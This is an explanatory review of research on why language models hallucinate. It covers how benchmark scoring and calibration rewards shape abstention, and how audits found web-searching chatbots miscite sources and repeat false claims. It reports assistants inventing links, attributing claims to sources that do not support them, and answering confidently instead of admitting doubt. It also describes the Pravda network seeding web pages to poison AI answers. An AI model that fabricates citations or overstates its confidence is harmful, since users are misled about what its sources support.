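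The wording of a model's reasoning is also not a reliable guide to how uncertain the model is. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive each reasoning step sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. Reasoning training alone did not make the wording match the model's confidence more closely. The three estimates often disagreed, so the size of the mismatch is unclear.

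Reasoning training also doesn't always reduce abstaining. o1-preview abstained more than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, and o3 abstained less than o1, so the rest of a developer's post-training evidently matters too. Comparing one model at several levels of reasoning effort, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues later did with GPT-5, removes some of these differences. It would also help to ask models how confident they are when a question is unanswerable. All the questions in Yoon's study had answers, so it didn't test whether a reasoning model that invents a weight for the dog would at least report low confidence in the dose.

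## 2025 and 2026: scoring and training that reward admitting doubt

Shi and colleagues showed on small models that rewarding only correct answers discourages "I don't know". In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, made a broader claim about how the whole industry trains and tests its models. They argue that predicting text produces some false statements even if the training text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests on which developers compete score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

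In one example, they asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Why predicting text produces errors

The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose the plausible statements on some subject consist of a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Imagine a recognition test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues proved that

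$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training text. It should be small in a base model, since training on text favours calibration.

The proof has two cases. If the test procedure accepts a tenth of all errors, each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model must write those errors at least a tenth of the time. If the procedure rejects a tenth of the valid text, a calibrated model must put about a tenth of its probability on rejected statements. Each rejected statement has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, so the valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula. The factor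 of 2 is there because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

For a birthday the model has never seen, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If people in the training text always give a date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365, each date has a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects every reply and gets half of the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.5%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

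A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would put all its probability on a reply that people in this training text never use, so $\delta$ would be 1 and the formula would guarantee nothing. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly.

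Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it processes tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters. The reasoning model R1 spells the word out and counts reliably. Reasoning can't recover a fact that was never in the training text, such as a person's birthday.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth separately from the training text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this because its set of valid statements can include some that are missing from the training text. But it assumes that the training text contains no errors, which is false of the web. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors to make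 models worse, so they regard their result as a lower limit.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on birthdays it doesn't know. To see whether developers have a reason to do this, Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular tests award points. Nine, including MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

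On the nine right-or-wrong tests, a model that signalled its doubts perfectly would rank below an otherwise identical model that always guessed. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much, because a model that stops guessing scores lower on nearly all the other tests. By contrast, they say a single test could stop models from opening every answer with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

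This part of the argument is plausible but less certain than the theorem. Tests do not alter a model, so the claim depends on developers choosing training methods and model versions that raise test scores. Kalai and colleagues ran no experiment to measure how strongly test scores influence those choices. The results of Shi and colleagues support the claim where the training reward has the same form as the tests. Preference training also pushes models towards overconfidence, independently of test scores.

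### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

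$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which seems to be a slip, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above a 67% chance of being right. Setting $t = 0$ removes the penalty, as in ordinary marking, so any guess is worth making.

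Negative marking is an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues mention several national exams that use it or have used it, including earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose also stating the confidence threshold in the question, and doing this in the main tests instead of in separate ones. An unstated penalty would favour whichever model happened to be as cautious as the test designer wanted. With a stated threshold, one model can be best at every level of caution, and researchers can check whether it answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of those right, as the threshold rises. They call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to write any probabilities. Artificial Analysis later created a separate test, AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers.

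### Two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it and the average score per 100 questions if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

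| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

The older o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but its error rate is 49 percentage points higher. If a right answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put the newer model ahead.

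Under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, the newer model still answered too often. It got 46% of the questions it attempted right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them. SimpleQA states no threshold, so this wasn't a failure to follow instructions. The comparison shows that a developer can greatly reduce errors with almost no loss of accuracy, but the post doesn't say what OpenAI changed in training to achieve this.

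### Would people use a model that abstains?

Much of the resistance to the proposal is commercial. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports an argument by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield that if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, users would quickly get frustrated and switch to a product that always answers. Xing also argued that estimating uncertainty properly could require much more computation, which companies have little incentive to pay for.

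The preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined gives some support to the worry about users, since raters disliked hedging. But the proposal need not lead to a 30% abstention rate. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA because those questions are obscure, and an assistant that abstained equally sensibly in ordinary use would do so less often if people's questions were easier. The threshold can also vary, so that a model guesses in a pub quiz but not when asked about a drug dose. Companies would still have an incentive to please users who prefer a confident answer to an honest one, but the proposal would stop the tests from adding to it.

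Kalai and colleagues argue that recognizing the limits of a model's knowledge can be easier than producing the right answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They also argue that even better models will not get everything right, because some questions have no available answer, so models will still need a way to handle the questions they can't answer correctly.

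They concede that their marking scheme is crude. It treats a date that is off by a day like one that is off by a century, and it has no category for an answer that is broadly right but vague about details. It also applies only one threshold at a time. At $t = 0.75$, a model gets the same point for a right answer whether its confidence was 76% or 99%, so a user learns only that it was above 75%.

### Rewarding an accurate number

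Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state the number itself. The model reasons, gives an answer, comments on how sure it should be and finishes with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

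$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The subtracted term disappears when $q = p$, so the model scores best by reporting the true probability, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. Giving the first at 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and giving the second at 30% earns 0.09. Giving the first at 100% confidence earns only 0.20.

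The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score every time by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, were open to this trick. Under the combined reward, it earns zero. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would be open to the trick even with the correctness term, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with an accurate 50% confidence would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero for an absurd answer at 0%.

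This reward is closely related to the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Multiply their points by $1-t$, which leaves the best decision unchanged: a right answer now earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. If the model answers whenever its confidence $q$ exceeds the threshold, and we average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

and a wrong one costs $\tfrac{1}{2}q^2$. Both figures are exactly half of the reward $R$. Training on $R$ therefore amounts to training for every level of caution at once. The difference is that a model trained this way never has to abstain. An answer with a 5% chance of being right still earns 0.0025, slightly more than nothing, so the model gives it and labels it 5%. Someone else has to decide whether 5% is worth showing to a user.

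### Results in and out of the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 (7B) on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two separate paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones. A good model would therefore be confident only when the paragraphs contained the evidence it needed.

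With the usual reward for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% of such questions right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69. The Brier score was 0.21. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from better average confidence and the rest from telling right answers from wrong ones.

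Two other research groups later reran the method on different models to compare it with their own methods. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Cohere, did so in *CALIBER*, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did so in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives the ECE in all three studies. "Familiar" questions are new questions of the kind used in training. "Other" questions come from different subjects, such as trivia for a model trained on maths. For the two Cohere models, the figures for other questions are simple averages over three tests.

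| Model and training questions | Familiar, correctness only | Familiar, combined reward | Other, correctness only | Other, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), maths | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Command R7B, maths | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| North Mini Code (30B), maths | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (8B), maths | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

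The combined reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) everywhere. The agreement is persuasive because neither of the other groups had a reason to favor this method. On familiar questions, accuracy changed by about one point at most. But on other questions, the ECE was still between 0.21 and 0.31, which is too high to take the confidence scores at face value.

Accuracy outside the training domain sometimes suffered. The 30-billion-parameter Cohere model answered 60% of GPQA's science questions correctly after training for correctness, but 43% after training with the combined reward. Damani and colleagues had a similar problem with one version of their maths model, which they first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning about uncertainty written by DeepSeek R1. It had the best calibration of their maths models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 48% for the base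 model and 51% for the version without this fine-tuning.

Since the new method also made the model discuss its uncertainty, Damani and colleagues checked whether the discussion alone was enough. Asking the model trained for correctness to discuss its doubts lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the combined reward to skip the discussion raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. Without the discussion, the combined-reward model's answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained for correctness, which suggests that a usable confidence figure need not take as much computation as Xing feared.

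### Confidence before and after reasoning

Kadavath and colleagues used separate measures for the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers, P(IK), and the probability that a finished answer is correct, P(True). Finlay and colleagues combine the two kinds of estimate in one reasoning model, which states its confidence before and after it works on a problem.

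The CALIBER method trains a model to estimate its confidence both before and after reasoning. The model attempts each maths problem several times. If it succeeds in six attempts out of ten, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 60% in all ten. The target after reasoning is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other four. For each estimate, the model receives a reward that shrinks with the squared distance from the target. It also receives a point for a correct answer.

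The choice of target matters more for the estimate made after reasoning. Before reasoning, targets of 100% or 0% for each attempt would be noisier but would lead to the same best report, because they still average 60%. After reasoning, a target of 60% for every attempt would train the model not to adjust its estimate based on its own solution.

Compared with the reward of Damani and colleagues, CALIBER lowered the later estimate's ECE on familiar maths problems from 0.092 to 0.028 in the 7B model and from 0.029 to 0.022 in the 30B model. These figures may make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of each training run to report. The results on other subjects don't have this problem. On GPQA, the larger model's ECE fell from 0.130 to 0.025 and its accuracy was 58%, so it avoided most of the earlier loss in accuracy.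 On SimpleQA, where it got only 5% of the questions right, its ECE was still 0.40.

To test the reasoning behind the method, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On familiar problems, the swap made the larger model much worse, with an ECE of 0.087 instead of 0.022, but barely affected the smaller model. On other subjects, it raised the ECE of both models on all three tests. This is decent support for matching the targets to the information available to the model, mainly outside the training domain. However, the models learned only a modest amount from their own reasoning. On other subjects, the smaller model's confidence rose by about five points on average when its answer was right and fell by about four when it was wrong.

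### Models that rarely write a low number

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues described an obstacle to all such training. They asked three open models, Qwen3 (8B), Gemma 4 (E2B) and OLMo 3 (7B), to solve maths problems and state a confidence in each answer. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards for the responses it produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has few chances to be rewarded for doing so when that is the right figure.

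Wang and colleagues formalise this by treating the confidence as a choice among fixed values. If the model writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns $u_i$ on average, and the current average over all values is $J$, then the push towards value $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the internal score that determines $\pi_i$. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a model that writes either "95%" or "30%". If it writes "30%" only 2% of the time, the push towards that figure is about 0.008. If it wrote the two figures equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as strong. The calculation simplifies real training, but Finlay and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. Their models' confidence before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values unless they trained it separately first.

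When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 with the combined reward, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not improve. The model seemed to be shifting between a few commonly used confidence figures to get the average right. In their test results, however, AUROC averaged over eight sets of maths problems rose from 0.72 to 0.82 after training. So the narrow starting range slows the learning but doesn't prevent it.

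Their remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Let the model answer each question 50 times and record its success rate.
2. Give each answer a confidence label halfway between that rate and its own result. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get $(0.6+1)/2 = 80\%$ and the wrong ones $(0.6+0)/2 = 30\%$. The average label is still 60%.
3. Select equal numbers of answers for every label, because otherwise 61% of the labels would be exactly 0% or 100%.
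4. Fine-tune the model to write these labels, and to imitate the reasoning only where the answer was right.

When training with the combined reward started from this version, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. Calibration and ranking also improved for the four other training methods Wang and colleagues tried. The fine-tuning did not work well alone, because on other subjects it lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence scores became more realistic on average but less useful for picking out errors.

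### Written rules and undisclosed rewards

OpenAI also addresses uncertainty in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's post about hallucinations says it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

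OpenAI's rule about expressing uncertainty predates the improvement on SimpleQA. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarizes the February 2025 Model Spec and lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a weaker kind of rule than the ones against lying and factual errors. OpenAI released o4-mini two months later, and it almost never abstained on SimpleQA, which suggests that a written rule has little effect unless training rewards models for following it.

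The rewards used to train deployed chat models are not public. The Model Spec describes the behaviour that OpenAI wants, but it doesn't include how training scored confident errors, hedged answers or "I don't know". OpenAI has not said whether gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains more because of a penalty for wrong answers, a reward for stated confidence, different training examples or something else. The methods with published rewards were tested on open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether any commercial assistant uses them.

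## 2025 and 2026: what chat assistants cite when they search the web

By 2025, the leading chat assistants could search the web and add links to their answers. A link lets the user check a claim only if it leads to a suitable page that contains the claim. In June 2025, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Gemini drew on a satirical radio segment, quoted a crude joke from it as though it were reporting, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. This example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

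Gemini's answer used a poor source, cited a page that didn't support the claim, and repeated a weak source's claim without a warning. The search engine and the model share responsibility for poor sources, because the search engine determines which pages reach the model, and the model usually writes the query and chooses among the results. An unsupported citation is the fault of the model or of the software that attaches the links, since the search engine doesn't write the answer. The missing warning is also the model's fault, because a model can write that it found nothing reliable even if every search result is bad.

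In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes a report. OpenAI warned at launch that the feature could confuse authoritative information with rumours.

### Finding an article that Google could find

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested whether assistants could identify the news article a passage came from. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied a passage from each article, choosing passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results. In February 2025 it gave the passages to eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

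Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60%. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity, an AI search service, and 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 answered more questions about people than o1 had, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

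Some publishers block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, so a tool may have had no access to an article that Google could find. Lack of access could excuse failing to find the article, but not naming a different one. Differences in access also don't explain the results well. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which declined to answer most often, and ten allowed Gemini, which gave only one completely correct answer.

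Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's responses contained invented or broken links. Search engines mostly return addresses of pages that exist, so the models probably invented the fake ones. Other links led to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL. This is a smaller problem for readers, because a faithful copy supports a claim as well as the original does. Citing the copy and the original as two separate sources, however, would mislead them.

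Few people paste a passage into a chatbot to find out where it came from, and the Tow Center acknowledges that its test may not reflect normal use. It also ran each query only once.

### News questions in 14 languages

The questions in the EBU and BBC study were closer to ordinary use. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions based on ones from their audiences, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 responses from May and June 2025 for accuracy, sourcing, context and handling of opinion.

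| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raised the totals considerably. Without it, 34% of responses had a significant problem and 18% had a significant sourcing problem. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its responses, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, for instance, Gemini listed the causes "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC.

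The prompt may have contributed to this, because every question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The study suggests that Gemini followed this instruction in wording only. Someone who asked the same question without the instruction might have seen fewer false attributions, so 72% may overstate the rate in ordinary use.

Accuracy varied much less than sourcing. Between 18% and 22% of each assistant's responses had significant accuracy problems, so Gemini was about as accurate as the others even though its citations were far worse. Users could therefore check Perplexity's answers more easily than Gemini's, but had little reason to expect fewer factual errors in them. However, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a 2026 Reuters Institute survey found that only 4% of respondents always or often click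 through from chatbots to the original sources.

The journalists found all three failures in assistants other than Gemini too:

- Poor sources: Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the Czech army's intelligence service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.
- Unsupported citations: asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references of this kind "ceremonial citations".
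- Missing warnings: Perplexity used a satirical column as evidence that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. Yle complained that assistants presented blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations without indicating that they differ in credibility.

One error fits none of these categories. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and treated the lack of coverage as a denial, concluding that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

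The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. In the BBC's own data, 51% of 362 responses had significant problems in the first round, compared with 37% of 237 in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, with no improvement for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The overall drop of 14 points is probably too large to be chance, but the products had changed as well as the models. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. This difference may hide some of the improvement, though the Tow Center results show that paid versions don't always make fewer errors.

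The raters were also journalists judging how assistants had used their own employers' work, and the broadcasters want more control over that use. The line between "some" and "significant" problems depends partly on the rater's opinion, though factual mistakes such as naming the wrong pope don't.

### When refusals disappeared

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a more adversarial test in which it asks chatbots about false claims spreading online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or give no answer.

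According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, because chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events now look them up and treat unreliable pages as credible.

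Correct answers also became more common, which the headline omits. If every response falls into one of the three categories, the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%, an improvement The Decoder also pointed out. Among responses that weren't refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, far short of doubling.

Whether the chatbots of 2025 were worse overall depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer. If a debunk earns one point, a refusal earns none and a repeated falsehood loses one, the score per 100 prompts falls only slightly, from 33 to 30. If a repeated falsehood loses three points, the score falls from −3 to −40.

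NewsGuard's other editions make the trend look much less regular. The December 2024 figures come from Sadeghi (2025), in *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, the June 2025 figures from NewsGuard (2025), and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Some of the debunk figures, and everything in the last column, are calculated from the other figures.

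| Edition | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked the claim | Repeated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The worst month was December 2024, when chatbots still left more than a fifth of the prompts unanswered. The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025. The models are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the choice of claims probably has a large effect. The June edition had 330 responses, which is consistent with putting ten claims to 11 chatbots in three ways. If every chatbot repeated one claim all three times, that would add ten points to the rate. NewsGuard attributed some of the June errors to fast-moving events such as the Israel-Iran war, when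 false claims spread before reporters could publish accurate accounts.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This rate is lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, so there is little basis for concluding that chatbots are either recovering or steadily getting worse. The series does clearly show that refusals disappeared between 2024 and 2025.

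The rates for individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) reported false claims in 10% of Claude's answers, 17% of Gemini's and 46% of Perplexity's in August 2025. Perplexity had repeated none a year earlier. Ten claims and three kinds of prompt would give 30 answers per chatbot, so Claude's 10% would be only three answers.

### Publishing for machines

Some of the false claims come from the Pravda network, a large group of websites in many languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. Few people read these sites. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) describes the network as designed to infect AI models.

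Copies of a claim can reach a model through its training text or an assistant's web search. They are most likely to turn up in a search when reliable outlets haven't covered the claim, because few other pages then match the question. Translating the claim lets it match questions in many more languages.

Like the copied travel listings in the museum example, the copies add no evidence, but a model that only counts pages will treat the claim as well supported. Blocking known sites helps only until the claim appears on a new site.

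In its May 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots failed to counter the Pravda network's claims 24% of the time. This figure includes non-answers, so chatbots repeated the claims less often than that. It also doesn't show how many of the failures the network caused, because the same claims circulate on social media and other sites, and a chatbot may accept a false premise in a question without having read any Pravda page. To measure the network's influence, researchers would have to check whether the assistants retrieved its pages, or remove those pages from the search results and ask again.

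### Comparing chatbots with ordinary search

When an assistant gives a bad answer, a search engine's results may be just as bad. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the two with NewsGuard's help. The researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots corrected the premise.

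On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. They also failed less often than the search engines, although the criteria for failure differed. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the narrative at all, and a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page gave only false information.

The chatbots seem to have done better because the models compared the pages and pointed out what was wrong. They didn't do better by avoiding state-controlled and state-aligned sites, which their answers cited about as often as the search engines linked to them. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Gemini's answer about Musk lacked this kind of warning.

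The summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews, which had recommended putting glue on pizza two years earlier, debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them.

Search still has a large effect on which pages an assistant cites, because reasoning can't make up for a good page that the search never returned. *SourceBench* (2026), a test of the quality of cited web pages, found that a model without reasoning could beat a reasoning model if it had better search.

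Even an assistant that cites good sites can repeat false claims. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal and colleagues (2026) found that Perplexity cited the most credible sites of the assistants compared, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible sites on sensitive topics. Perplexity also had one of the lowest rates of sourcing problems in the EBU and BBC study. Yet it repeated almost half of the false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, whereas Gemini, which had by far the worst sourcing in the EBU and BBC study, repeated relatively few. The studies used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the contrast makes sense if citing well and rejecting a false premise are separate skills, and it means that no single audit can identify the most trustworthy assistant.

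### What the companies reply, and why audits age

Google told NPR that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use, and that many of the "failed" responses gave helpful context and links. The objection about normal use applies even more strongly to NewsGuard's regular audits, which include prompts written to get around safeguards. When a chatbot follows an instruction to write up a false story, this shows little about how it judges sources. The failure rate on selected false claims also doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. Such tests are still useful for seeing what happens when false pages are common and reliable ones are scarce, because a random sample of everyday questions would include few such cases.

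Microsoft's response shows why repeating an audit is difficult. After NPR sent the company the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries. A second test with the same questions would produce a better score even if the model were no better at judging sources. New questions avoid this problem, but then the score may change only because the new questions are easier or harder.

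For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive civic questions. The errors were often out-of-date answers. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. In the EBU study a year earlier, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had all named Francis as the current pope after his death, though Copilot also gave the date he died.

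Repeating the questions daily also showed that some errors came and went. Several models correctly answered on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. When researchers ask each question only once, as the Tow Center did, this variation mostly averages out over hundreds of queries, but a single answer doesn't reliably predict what the next user will see.

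In another case, Gemini reported that 12,210 people had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. Gemini could have cited good sources for both of the original numbers, but no source could have supported the result.

A published correction doesn't always help either. In a separate analysis in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from multiple models about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had written about them. Before the article appeared, a model might have found no reliable page on the subject, but afterwards there was at least one.

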